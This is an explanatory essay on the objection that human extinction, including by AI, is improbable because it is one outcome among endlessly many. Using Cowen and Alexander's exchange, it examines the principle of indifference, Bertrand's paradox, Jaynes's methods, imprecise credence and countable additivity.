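# Probabilities for unlikely catastrophes, and the objection that doom is one outcome among endless possibilities

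## The objection and the probability terms it uses

Human extinction has never happened, so researchers can't calculate its probability from past cases. Those who study catastrophic risk mostly ask forecasters and subject experts for estimates, which vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives two examples for artificial intelligence. In 2023, nine expert forecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. Another study, of 89 superforecasters (people who were among the most accurate in short-range forecasting tournaments) and other experts, produced an estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by the end of this century. The two questions differ in date and severity, which explains some but hardly all of the eightyfold gap.

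Some people react to such figures by rejecting all the high ones at a stroke. The future, they reply, could go in endlessly many ways; extinction is only one of them; so its probability must be tiny. The reply has an obvious appeal, because it seems to require no knowledge of AI, pandemics or asteroids. If it worked, it would work against every forecast of extinction, whatever the supposed cause. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

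1. The future can go in an unbounded number of ways.
2. Nothing favours one of these ways over another.
3. Human extinction is one of them.
4. Therefore the probability of human extinction is tiny.

People rarely state the argument this baldly, and they tend to leave premise 2 unstated. The conclusion does not follow without it, because premises 1 and 3 concern only how many futures there are, not how likely any of them is.

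### Cowen's version

The best-known statement of the objection is *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post by Tyler Cowen, the George Mason University economist who co-founded the blog. Its main theme is that most living Americans have known only a quiet stretch of history, with their country dominant and no radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring such change. Nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuel use had much idea what would follow, and Cowen thinks nobody can predict the effects of AI any better. He concludes that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He counts existential risk from AI (the risk that it causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) as one of many distant possibilities. "All the possibilities are distant,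 I cannot stress that enough," he writes, and he thinks the fact that this risk is on a par with the others should not impress anybody very much.

Premises 1 and 3 are easy to find in that passage, and so is premise 2 if agnosticism means declining to favour any future over the rest. But the numbered argument is a reconstruction, because Cowen never counts futures, assigns them equal weights or attaches a figure to "distant". His remark about specific scenarios is true, because any story about the future becomes unlikely once it contains enough detail. "Existential risk from AI" does not belong on the list of specific scenarios, though, because it covers every course of events that ends with AI destroying humanity, whether quickly or over a century, by accident or by somebody's design.

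His practical conclusion, that society "should take the plunge", also doesn't rest on the small probability alone. He imagines a reader asking whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, and answers that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. He argues that the old stability is ending anyway, so society has to choose between uncertain futures, and the ones with AI at least bring benefits, including help against other existential risks. He also supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and has funded some of it. This position is more careful than simple reassurance, but it has a gap. The options can all be uncertain without being equally dangerous, and comparing them requires the risk estimates that a radical agnostic declines to make.

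### Alexander's reply and the alien starship

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. He says people had reasoned this way for years about when powerful AI would arrive, treating their ignorance of the date as a reason to think it was far off.

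This summary is unkind to Cowen, who expects a lot of bad disruption but even more good. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* records a response from Cowen and a further one from Alexander. They argued partly over whether Alexander had misunderstood the original post.

Alexander admits that he has trouble working out the strong form of Cowen's argument, and he offers three candidates. He tests them mainly against an imagined case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nothing like this has happened before, and the uncertainty could hardly be more radical.

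On the first reading, Cowen is appealing to a track record. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so it takes a strong argument to justify abandoning a very low estimate, and nobody has one under this much uncertainty. Alexander replies that approaching starships have no track record, and neither does AI more intelligent than humans. One can use the record of something similar, but the choice of record then needs to be justified. By his rough count, the history of major inventions suggests a danger near 0%, while the history of hominid species replaced by cleverer successors suggests one near 100%.

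The second reading is the objection in its pure form. Alexander lists ways in which the starship's visit might turn out. The aliens might be peaceful and want to share their technology. They might be scientists who have come to study humanity, or missionaries, or they might need uranium for their reactor and then leave. They might have died long ago, leaving the ship empty, or they might like great heat, plan to colonise Venus and not care about Earth. He supposes that the list runs to a hundred outcomes, the last of which is that the aliens kill all humans. One outcome in a hundred gives a 1% chance of death, so by this reasoning nobody need worry about the giant alien ship. He adds that he could get the figure below 0.5% by thinking of more outcomes. In his view, the reasoning fails because it assumes that the outcomes are equally specific and equally likely.

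The third reading is a rule that anything nobody has shown to be true gets a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the early weeks of Covid-19. By his account, doctors found no study of whether the new virus passed between people and announced that there was "no evidence" that it did, although they also had no evidence that it didn't.

The second of the three fits Cowen's words best. He calls AI catastrophe a distant possibility "just like every other future", and the sentence about specific scenarios, which Alexander does not quote, also supports the second. The comparisons with fire and the printing press, both of which humanity survived and benefited from, give some support to the first.

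### The starship in terms of probability

A few definitions help explain exactly where the 1% comes from. An *outcome* is one fully specified way things could turn out. It includes the day the ship arrives, the weight of uranium its crew asks for, the government that sells it, and more details than anyone could write out. An *event* is a set of outcomes, and each line of Alexander's list is an event. "The aliens kill all humans" contains the outcomes in which they do it on purpose, those in which their reactor explodes in orbit, and those in which a microbe from the hull kills everyone after the crew has left. What people usually call a scenario is also an event, because it specifies some details and leaves the rest open.

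A *partition* is a set of events that do not overlap and that cover every possibility, so exactly one of them happens. Alexander's list is not a partition, because its lines can overlap. Most of them describe who the aliens are or what they want, while the last describes what happens to humanity. Missionaries or careless uranium buyers could also wipe out the human race, which would make two lines true at once. Even someone who favors equal shares therefore has no basis for giving each line 1%, because several of the other lines also include the danger described in the last.

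Suppose, though, that someone repairs the list, so that the hundred lines A₁ to A₁₀₀ do form a partition, with every fatal outcome on line 100. Then their probabilities must sum to 1:

P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A₁₀₀) = 1

The same holds for every partition, long or short. The total can be pictured as a fixed quantity of *probability mass* divided among the cases. On a list of a hundred cases, the rule fixes the average share at 1/100, but it does not fix any individual share. If the ship has changed course three times to stay aimed at Earth and has answered no signals, an astronomer might put 0.40 on line 100 and spread the remaining 0.60 over the other ninety-nine lines, at about 0.006 each. Her numbers satisfy the rule, as would a hundred shares of 0.01.

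So "one of a hundred possibilities" means "a 1% chance" only if we add a further principle, that cases the evidence does not distinguish get equal probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, and it states premise 2 of the objection in numerical terms. Alexander's joke about getting under 0.5% shows why it is odd to rely on the principle here. He needs a list of at least 201 possibilities, and he can add the extra ones without learning anything about the ship.

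The astronomer's 0.40 is her *credence*, her degree of belief in a claim expressed as a probability, rather than a property of the ship. A colleague with other information may reasonably hold a different credence. Her *prior* is the probability she gave the claim before considering a particular body of evidence. Her prior with respect to the course changes may have been 0.05. Once she has reached 0.40, that figure is her prior with respect to whatever the telescopes pick up next. Premise 2 also depends on the evidence a person has, because it concerns what that evidence favours. It might hold for someone who has learned only that a ship exists and fail for the same person a day later, when they have more evidence.

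Alexander's rule for total ignorance is in tension with his criticism. He thinks someone asked "are bloxors greeblic?", a question with two invented words, should answer 50%. But this is also equal weighting, over two cases instead of a hundred. Applied to the starship, with "kills everyone" and "does not" as the two cases, the rule gives 50% where the longer list gave 1%, so ignorance alone cannot be the source of both figures.

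Alexander's other demand, that a person with a definite view should name a figure and make a specific case for it, holds up better. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, and asks whether Cowen's "distant possibility" also means 33%, or 5–10%, or 1%. He complains that a phrase that fits all of these lets people avoid being called arrogant while still telling everyone not to worry. The complaint is fair, although he does not derive the 33% in his post and says only that he has thought about the question a lot.

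### The ease of describing destruction

Cowen's best point doesn't depend on the number of possible futures. He observes in the Marginal Revolution post that destruction is easier than creation, and also easier to describe. A story of doom can end with "boom!", whereas an account of how a civilisation keeps going would have to cover countless arrangements that no one person understands. So the longer someone reasons about the future from a blank slate, the harder it becomes to see how society keeps working, and the more pessimistic they grow, whether or not the pessimism is justified. In the same month, in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Cowen endorsed most of a related complaint by the psychologist Steven Pinker, that people worried about AI add one dubious assumption to another until their reasoning no longer rests on experience.

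How much should this change anyone's estimate? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, gives an answer if one treats the existence of a persuasive argument for catastrophe as the evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(argument exists | catastrophe is coming) / P(argument exists | catastrophe is not coming)

Odds here are the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of no catastrophe, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose Cowen is right that clever people would produce a persuasive case for doom almost regardless of the facts. As an illustration, let the probability of such a case be 95% if catastrophe is coming and 90% if it is not. The ratio is then about 1.06. Someone who started at 1% should end at about 1.05%, and someone who started at 30% should end at about 31%. Cowen's warning is therefore a sound correction for anyone who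 moved from 1% to 30% because of vivid stories and long discussions. It does not help anyone decide whether to start at 1% or 30%, and it cannot replace examining each argument. Some arguments contain a step that a test could have refuted but did not, and for those the ratio may be well above 1.

Cowen presents the ease of destruction as a reason why doom is easy to narrate. But if wrecking a complicated system really is easier than building or maintaining one, that is also some reason to expect wreckage.

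### Cowen since 2023, and two neighbouring complaints

Cowen has remained sceptical. Cowen (2023) republished the essay in The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, with the sentences on distant possibilities unchanged. In a May 2023 interview, announced in his blog post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he put the burden of proof on those worried about AI risk, who he thought needed to make a more convincing case. By 2025 his emphasis had shifted. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) foresaw an age of unprecedented flourishing and a crisis about what it is to be a person.

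Cowen's 2026 argument against the worriers is about money. In an early version of it, a Bloomberg column, Cowen (2023) reported that AI pessimists almost always say, when he asks, that they have not adjusted their investments to match their beliefs. He returned to it in August in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), replying to the journalist Tom Chivers. Chivers had explained that he expects AI to enrich the economy enormously, so betting against the market would be foolish. He also sees a real chance that AI kills everyone, which would make any winnings worthless. Cowen suggests keeping an ordinary portfolio and spending five or ten thousand dollars a year on out-of-the-money puts, options that pay only if prices fall a long way. He says many of the bad scenarios include a period of alarm before the end, when the options would pay. Hardly any worriers buy them,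 which suggests to him that deep down they don't expect things to turn out so badly.

This is only weak evidence about what the worriers believe. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, notes that the investment advice he has had from people concerned with AI safety was mostly bullish, and that "buy Nvidia" paid off well. A person who expects a boom with some chance of a sudden end has little use for a put option. Even if every worrier were insincere, that would not change the probability of extinction, for which Cowen still gives no figure.

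Two other sceptics quoted in September 2026 hold a view that is easy to confuse with the objection. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), calls predictions of extinction by AI "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz tells The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and the newspaper quotes a line from her book that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". Both are saying that nobody knows the probability, whereas the objection requires that anybody can know it is tiny just by reflecting on how many futures there are. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably nearer the truth, a judgement that must rest on something other than cluelessness.

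## Why equal weights depend on how possibilities are listed

The rule that turns "one of a hundred possibilities" into "a 1% chance" comes from the mathematics of gambling. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of it in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. To find the probability of an event, one divides everything that might happen into equally possible cases, counts the cases in which the event occurs, and divides by the total number of cases. Two dice can land in 36 ways, and six of these add up to seven, so the probability of a seven is 6/36. Laplace calls cases equally possible when we are equally undecided about them. He adds that any one of them, picked at will, probably won't occur, because only one case favours it and several exclude it. This reasoning is right for dice,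 but the objection to forecasts of extinction applies it to the whole future.

Laplace knew that counting cases could mislead unless one first worked out how probable each case was. Two throws of a coin have four equally possible results, and three of them include a head, so the chance of at least one head is 3/4. But a player who throws a head first has no need to throw again, so the game can also be described as having three results: heads; tails then heads; tails then tails. Laplace's older contemporary d'Alembert treated these three as equally possible, which gives 2/3. Laplace corrected this by giving heads on the first throw a probability of 1/2 and the other two results 1/4 each, because "heads" covers two of the original four cases.

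In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes named the rule the principle of indifference. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science John D. Norton points out that Keynes, immediately after defining the rule, warned that it may lead to contradictions as it stands.

### Where equal weighting works

A die is an even cube, and a player who rolls it hard can't control which face comes up. Thorough shuffling of a pack of cards breaks the link between where a card starts and where it ends up. In these cases we know something about the mechanism, rather than merely lacking reasons to favour one outcome. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, describes the physical symmetry involved, in which every fact that favours one outcome has a corresponding fact that favours each of the others.

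Predictions based on physical symmetry can be accurate. In *Indifference*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989) gives the example of Buffon's needle, in which somebody drops a needle on a floor marked with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart. If every position and every angle is equally likely, the needle crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 32%, and actual trials agree very well with this. The agreement depends on how needles fall, though. If a hidden magnet turned the needle parallel to the lines, somebody who didn't know about the magnet would make the same calculation and get the wrong answer.

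Norton gives a simpler example, in which two coins lie on display and nobody has told us how they got there. If they were fairly tossed, the probability of one head and one tail is 1/2. If a collector laid them out, the list of possible arrangements is the same, but one head and one tail is very likely because a collector wants visitors to see both sides.

Van Fraassen suspects that older versions of the principle always confused "we have no reason" with "there is no reason". The objection's second premise, that nothing favours one future over another, has the same ambiguity. It could mean that no process in the world makes some futures likelier than others, as with the faces of a fair die. This is plainly false, because people and physical laws push events in particular directions. It could also mean that we know of nothing that favours one future. This is at least arguable, but then the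 success of equal weights with dice doesn't support using them for futures.

Equal weights can give a tiny probability to the world as it actually is, as they did for the solar system. In the 1730s Daniel Bernoulli wanted to explain why the orbits of the six known planets all lie within 7.5° of the plane of the sun's equator. Treating every angle up to 90° as equally likely, he gave each orbit a 1/12 chance of lying that close, and all six a chance of (1/12)⁶, about 3 in 10 million. Buffon instead measured the inclinations between the orbits, took 180° as the maximum, and got (1/24)⁵, about 1 in 10 million. Both men reasonably concluded that the planets had not been scattered at random.

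### The starship list, rewritten

Return to the alien starship, and assume that each list below is a partition. Equal weights then give these results:

| List of possibilities | Deadly cases | All cases | Probability that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship kills everyone, or it does not | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| One deadly case and 99 harmless ones | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 50 deadly cases and 99 harmless ones | 50 | 149 | 34% |

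The third row divides "the aliens kill all humans" from the second row into fifty ways of doing it, such as a plague, a redirected asteroid or an exploding reactor. The evidence is the same in all three rows, but the probability ranges from 1% to 50%, and dividing the possibilities further can push it even closer to 0 or 1. Experiments have found that people's own estimates also tend to follow whatever list they are given.

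In a related example on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines aliens whose religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. He asks whether this counts as one scenario in the way that "the aliens want to study us" does. The natural remedy would be to make every entry on the list equally detailed, but nobody has a measure of detail that settles how many scenarios about alien missionaries should count as much as one in which aliens massacre us.

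Another remedy is to apply equal weights only after dividing the possibilities as finely as they will go. This explains the error in d'Alembert's three cases, two of which were finer than the third. Norton thinks the remedy fails in general, because many questions have no finest division. His example is the colour of a book nobody has seen. Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, and any range within that can be divided into smaller ranges without end. The starship's time of arrival can be divided endlessly too.

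Norton shows that equal weights can conflict even with a finite number of possibilities. In one example, someone has picked a square by an unknown method from a diamond of 13 squares, arranged in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. The columns have the same lengths as the rows. If each row gets a probability of 1/5, so do the single squares at the top and bottom. Both are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But if each column gets 1/5, the middle column has only 1/5. Giving the 13 squares equal weights avoids the conflict, but only by assuming that the unknown method picked squares rather than rows or columns.

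### Cubes and chords

The same problem arises with measurable quantities, even when the possibilities aren't given as a list. In van Fraassen's best-known example, a factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that a cube has an edge of 1 cm or less?

- The edge is between 0 and 2 cm, and half of that range is 1 cm or less. The answer is 1/2.
- The area of a face is between 0 and 4 cm², and a cube with a 1 cm edge has a face of 1 cm². The answer is 1/4.
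- The volume is between 0 and 8 cm³, and the same cube has a volume of 1 cm³. The answer is 1/8.

The three descriptions cover the same cubes, so a person who knows only the maximum size has as much reason to spread probability evenly over edge lengths as over areas or volumes.

The cube factory problem also arises for extinction. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction every year for a century, and that somebody claims to have no idea what that risk is. If this person spreads probability evenly over the annual risk r, from 0 to 1, the chance of surviving all hundred years is the average of (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ over every value of r, which is 1/101. Extinction within the century is then about 99% likely. If the person instead spreads probability evenly over the risk for the whole century, extinction is 50% likely. Neither figure is a serious estimate, but each is as defensible an expression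 of ignorance as the 1% for the starship.

The most famous puzzle of this kind is older and comes from Joseph Bertrand, a nineteenth-century French mathematician. He drew an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of the triangle. The answer depends on how the chord is chosen. If one end is fixed at a corner and the other is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, the chord is longer when the other end falls on the third of the circle opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3. If the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to take any value up to the radius, the chord is longer when that distance is less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2. If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere in the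 circle, the chord is longer when the midpoint falls within a smaller circle with the same centre and half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that the question is "badly posed" and that none of the three answers is right or wrong. Many later writers have agreed and asked for more information about how the chord is drawn. But as van Fraassen points out, the principle of indifference was supposed to supply a probability when such information is missing. If we must first learn which quantity to treat as evenly distributed, we no longer need the principle.

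### Jaynes's search for the right description

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle mathematically. He asked which changes to a problem would leave it the same problem, rather than which cases look alike, and required the answer to stay the same under all of them. In Bertrand's puzzle, the chords could come from someone throwing long straws at the circle with no skill. The puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so the answer shouldn't change if somebody enlarges the circle or moves it slightly, and 1/2 is the only answer that meets this requirement.

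His method also works for the cubes, provided that the range of sizes excludes zero. If the choice of centimetres or inches makes no difference, the weight of the range from a to b must be proportional to log b − log a. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that the edge is under 2 cm is then log 2 / log 3, or 0.631. The faces of these cubes have areas between 1 and 9 cm², and the probability that a face is under 4 cm² is log 4 / log 9, which is also 0.631, so length and area no longer give contradictory answers.

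The same problem arises with a glass that holds 10 cc of wine and water, at least 1 cc of each. Suppose we want the probability that at least half is water. The logarithmic rule gives 0.267 when applied to the share of water and 0.5 when applied to the ratio of wine to water. Norton quotes a 1973 passage in which Jaynes conceded that his method could not handle the problem, because so much is unspecified that no answer can stay the same under every change that ought to make no difference.

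Norton turns this into a general result. If we know only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, we can redescribe it in many perfectly symmetrical ways, and no probability distribution stays the same under all of them. A distribution that did would have to give every interval a probability of zero, and then the total couldn't be 1. So Jaynes's method works when we know enough to say which changes are irrelevant, as we do with straws thrown on a floor. It works less well the more ignorant we are, and the objection assumes that we are very ignorant.

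Jaynes also championed the *maximum entropy* rule, which is useful when we have some information but not enough to fix every probability. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over n cases:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

The rule selects the distribution with the highest H among those that fit the information. If we know only the list of n cases, each case gets probability 1/n. If we learn that a die's average roll is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the probabilities rise steadily from about 5% for a one to about 35% for a six, which is as even as that average allows.

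The astronomer who put 0.40 on the deadly line of the starship list and spread the rest evenly was in effect following this rule, though her 0.40 came from the ship's behaviour and not from entropy. Without such evidence, the rule gives the same 50%, 1% or 34% as the table, depending on the list. For continuous quantities such as the size of a cube, one must choose a reference distribution before calculating entropy, which is again the choice between edge, area and volume. Maximum entropy is a good way to avoid assuming more than we know, but it can be applied only after someone has chosen the cases.

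### White and Norton on what ignorance is

The philosopher Roger White thinks critics gave up on the principle of indifference too quickly. He argues that the paradoxes come from mistaken judgements about evidence, made before anybody assigns a probability. In the cube example, the possible face areas can be divided into four equal bands, A₁ to A₄, and the cubes with edges of up to 1 cm are exactly those in A₁. Somebody who spreads probability evenly over edges treats the evidence for A₁ as equal to the evidence for "A₂ or A₃ or A₄". Somebody who spreads it evenly over areas treats the evidence for A₁ as equal to the evidence for A₂ alone. If both were right, the evidence for A₂ would equal the evidence for "A₂ or A₃ or A₄", which is absurd, because the second claim includes the first and two further bands. So at least one of the two judgements is false, and the paradox does not refute the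 principle that equal evidence calls for equal credence.

The objection needs a broader principle than the one *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* attributes to Keynes and White, which is that evidentially symmetric propositions deserve equal credence. Their principle doesn't say that a person with no evidence should regard all possibilities as symmetric. *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's defence of even this narrower principle fails. Even if the defence succeeds, anyone who wants the 1% figure in the starship example must show that the evidence for "kills everyone" is no stronger than the evidence for "wants to buy uranium", and likewise for the other ninety-eight lines. That requires an argument about aliens, which the objection was meant to make unnecessary.

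Norton instead blames the assumption that treating possibilities alike means giving them equal probabilities. He keeps the principle that we should treat possibilities alike when no reason distinguishes them, which he considers a platitude. If we are completely ignorant, then combining two possibilities, dividing one into parts, or swapping a claim for its denial shouldn't change our state of belief. He illustrates the swap with a codebook in which a number stands for "sea". We then learn that a different codebook is in use, in which the number stands for "not sea". If we know nothing about the message, we are no more or less inclined to believe it than before.

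Norton shows that only one state of belief meets these conditions. It gives the same value, which he calls I, to every claim that could be either true or false. "The ship kills everyone", "the ship kills everyone by accident" and "the ship does not kill everyone" all get I. Probabilities cannot behave like this, because the probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it could be true. On this account, a completely ignorant person who called extinction very unlikely would have to call survival very unlikely too.

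Using the single value I has two serious drawbacks. It doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on defence against the ship, and it implies that "an accident kills everyone" is as well supported as "something kills everyone", which would surprise most people. Norton points to *Principles of Indifference* (Eva 2019) for a related approach that avoids the second problem. Under that approach, the broader claim has more support than the narrower one, but we don't compare claims that exclude each other, such as "the aliens are missionaries" and "the aliens are scientists". This is a reasonable way to describe not knowing, but someone who declines to compare possibilities can't also say that one of them is remote.

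### The 50% rule

Alexander's own rule, that a person totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability, fails the test he sets for Cowen. Norton retells an example from Keynes about a book of unknown colour. Since we know nothing about the colour, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 to the book being red, 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue. These colours exclude one another, so their probabilities can't total more than 1, but they already add up to 3/2.

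The 50% rule runs into the same problem even with nonsense words. Suppose a bloxor can't be more than one of greeblic, plimmish and torvid. Giving each claim a probability of 50% is impossible, because the total would be 150%. A defender can answer that our uncertainty is no longer total, since we know the words exclude one another. But then the rule doesn't apply to any claim we understand, because we always know some of the things it excludes. The rule also fails for conjunctions. If "bloxors are greeblic" and "bloxors are greeblic and heavy" both have a probability of 50%, then greeblic bloxors are certain to be heavy, which we can't infer from knowing nothing about bloxors.

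A probability of 50% is right if the questioner tosses a fair coin to decide whether to ask "are bloxors greeblic?" or "are bloxors non-greeblic?" The coin toss makes "yes" the correct answer half the time, whatever bloxors are like. But people who ask about extinction don't choose their wording by tossing a coin.

### A range instead of a number

Perhaps it is a mistake to ask for a number at all from someone who has no idea whether a claim is true. *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008), a blog post about a talk by White, describes the now common view that such a person should have a credence spread over a range, such as everything from 0 to 1, because greater precision ought to rest on real knowledge. Weatherson (2005) defends a similar view in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* He argues that uncertainty is our default state and that being able to treat a claim as a risk,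 with definite odds, is a cognitive achievement, whereas indifference principles make it trivial.

Formally, an *imprecise credence* is the set of all probability functions that the evidence allows. Each function obeys the ordinary rules of probability and changes by Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. An astronomer who has watched the ship for a week might allow every probability of disaster from 0.01 to 0.5. Suppose the ship then does something that is ten times as likely if it is hostile as if it is not. The bottom of her range rises to about 0.09 and the top to about 0.91, so she should be more worried even though her estimate is no more precise.

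This is the best formal version of "we simply cannot know", but it doesn't justify calling the probability of extinction tiny. Calling a probability tiny means that the top of its range is low. Someone with no evidence has a range that runs up to 1, and lowering the top takes evidence or argument, just as raising the bottom does. The range for humanity's survival is equally wide. If Cowen's radical agnosticism is a credence of this kind, he can't call extinction distant, though he can refuse to call it likely. Reporting the bottom of the range as if it were the whole range would be even worse. Norton notes that ignorance can't be treated as a probability of zero, because the probabilities in a partition can't all be zero and no later evidence can raise a zero under Bayes' rule.

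The widest range has a similar defect. If the astronomer starts with every probability between 0 and 1, her range still stretches from 0 to 1 after the ship's hostile act, because some of her starting probabilities were arbitrarily close to 0 and others to 1. Hardly any evidence short of proof could narrow it, so a range is most useful to people who know a little and can rule out the extremes.

Wilcox (2019) argues in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference and Against the Wide Interval* that, intuitively, our confidence in any particular outcome should fall as the list of possibilities grows, whereas a range from 0 to 1 stays the same however long the list is. The intuition is sound for a lottery that sells more tickets, because every new ticket is a new way to lose. But naming the ninety-nine harmless starship scenarios added no new way to survive, because "the ship does not kill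 everyone" already included them.

The best-known objection to imprecise credence is *dilation*, in which learning something turns a precise credence into an imprecise one. White's coin example adapts easily to the starship. A defector from the crew knows whether the ship is hostile. She takes a fair coin and writes "hostile" on one side and "harmless" on the other, with the true word on the heads side. She paints the coin so that nobody else can tell heads from tails, and tosses it. Before it lands, everyone's credence in heads is 1/2. It lands with "hostile" facing up. Now everyone knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the ship is hostile, so their credence in heads must equal their credence that the ship is hostile.

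White argues that the sight of the word tells a clueless person nothing about the ship and nothing about whether the coin landed heads. The credence in heads should therefore still be 1/2, which means that the credence in "hostile" must have been 1/2 all along. For someone with an imprecise credence, the calculation goes differently. Let c be the probability of "hostile" according to one function in the set. Then

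P(heads | "hostile" faces up) = ½c / (½c + ½(1 − c)) = c

Since c takes every value from 0 to 1, so does the new credence in heads. If "harmless" had come up, the new credence would have been 1 − c, which covers the same range. This person knows before the toss that, whichever word comes up, their precise credence of 1/2 that a fair coin landed heads will become completely vague, which looks irrational.

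The usual reply is that the vagueness is appropriate, because once the word is visible, asking whether the fair coin landed heads amounts to asking about the ship, and this person has no evidence about the ship. The formula also shows a weak step in White's argument. Someone who began at 0.9 for "hostile" should move to 0.9 for heads, so the word does carry information about the coin unless the person's credence in "hostile" was already 1/2. The argument also proves too much. It would work equally well for "the aliens are missionaries" and "the aliens are scientists", so these two claims and "hostile" would each get 1/2 even though they exclude one another, as with the colours of Keynes's book.

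Dilation still has a practical drawback. Offered a bet that wins three dollars on heads and loses two on tails, this person would accept before the toss but have no clear verdict afterwards, and so might prefer not to look at the coin. A defender of imprecise credence has to accept that or add a rule for choosing. But the dispute is between a range that reaches up to 1 and a flat 50%, so neither side gives a clueless person a low probability that the ship kills everyone.

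## What an infinite set of possibilities implies

The lists of futures so far have been finite, but the objection's first premise is that the future can go in endlessly many ways. Anyone who takes this literally has to give up equal weights, because standard probability theory has no way to assign them to infinitely many futures numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. The infinite set seems to strengthen the conclusion because one case out of infinitely many sounds even less likely than one out of a hundred, but that comparison assumes equal weights.

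### Why equal shares don't add up

Number the possible futures 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and assume that exactly one of them will happen. Mathematicians call such a list countably infinite. The standard axioms of probability, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, include a rule called *countable additivity*. If events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities:

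P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

The sum of an endless series is the number that its running totals approach. One of the futures is certain to happen, so their probabilities must sum to 1.

Now give every future the same probability p. As Bartha (2004) explains in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, no value of p works:

- If p is above zero, the first N futures have a total probability of N × p, which passes 1 once N is larger than 1/p. If p is one in a billion, the first two billion futures already add up to 2.
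- If p is zero, every running total is zero, and so is the sum.

The objection's first two premises therefore conflict, if "nothing favours one future over another" means that the futures are equally probable.

At most n futures can have a probability of 1/n or more, because n + 1 of them would total more than 1. No more than ten futures can have a probability of 10% or above, and no more than a thousand can have 0.1% or above. So the objection is right that nearly all the futures on an infinite list are very improbable. But we can't infer from this which futures are the exceptions, or how probable a large group of improbable futures is in total.

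### An example with infinitely many catastrophes

Suppose scenario 1 has a probability of 1/2, scenario 2 has 1/4, and each later scenario has half the probability of the one before. The probabilities add up to 1. They are also the chances that the first head in a series of fair coin tosses comes on the first toss, the second, and so on.

If the even-numbered scenarios are the catastrophes, the probability of catastrophe is

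1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = (1/4) / (1 − 1/4) = 1/3

If every tenth scenario is a catastrophe, it is

1/1024 + 1/1024² + 1/1024³ + … = (1/1024) / (1 − 1/1024) = 1/1023

The starting point matters as well as the spacing:

| Catastrophic scenarios | Share of the list | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, … | one in two | 1/3, or 33% |
| 10, 20, 30, … | one in ten | 1/1023, or 0.1% |
| 1, 11, 21, … | one in ten | 512/1023, or 50% |

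All three rows have infinitely many catastrophes and infinitely many harmless scenarios, so the number of scenarios can't explain why the probabilities differ. The second and third rows also have the same share of catastrophes. The rows differ in how probability is distributed among the scenarios, and somebody has to judge that from evidence about the scenarios.

### Exact points and ranges

Equal weighting does work for some infinite sets. If the alien starship is equally likely to arrive at any moment between noon and one o'clock, the probability that it arrives within a given range of times is proportional to the length of that range, so it has a probability of 1/4 of arriving in the first fifteen minutes. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014) explain in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* why this causes no contradiction. Each exact moment has a probability of zero,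 but nobody can number all the moments in an hour 1, 2, 3 and so on. Countable additivity only covers events that can be numbered this way, so it doesn't require these zeros to add up to 1.

The ship will nevertheless arrive at some exact moment, even though that moment had a probability of zero. Parker (2012) notes in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* that in standard theory an event with zero probability need not be impossible. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, treats the curves that statisticians draw over continuous quantities as devices for calculating the probability that a value falls within a range. In practice people only measure ranges, because every measurement stops after some number of decimal places.

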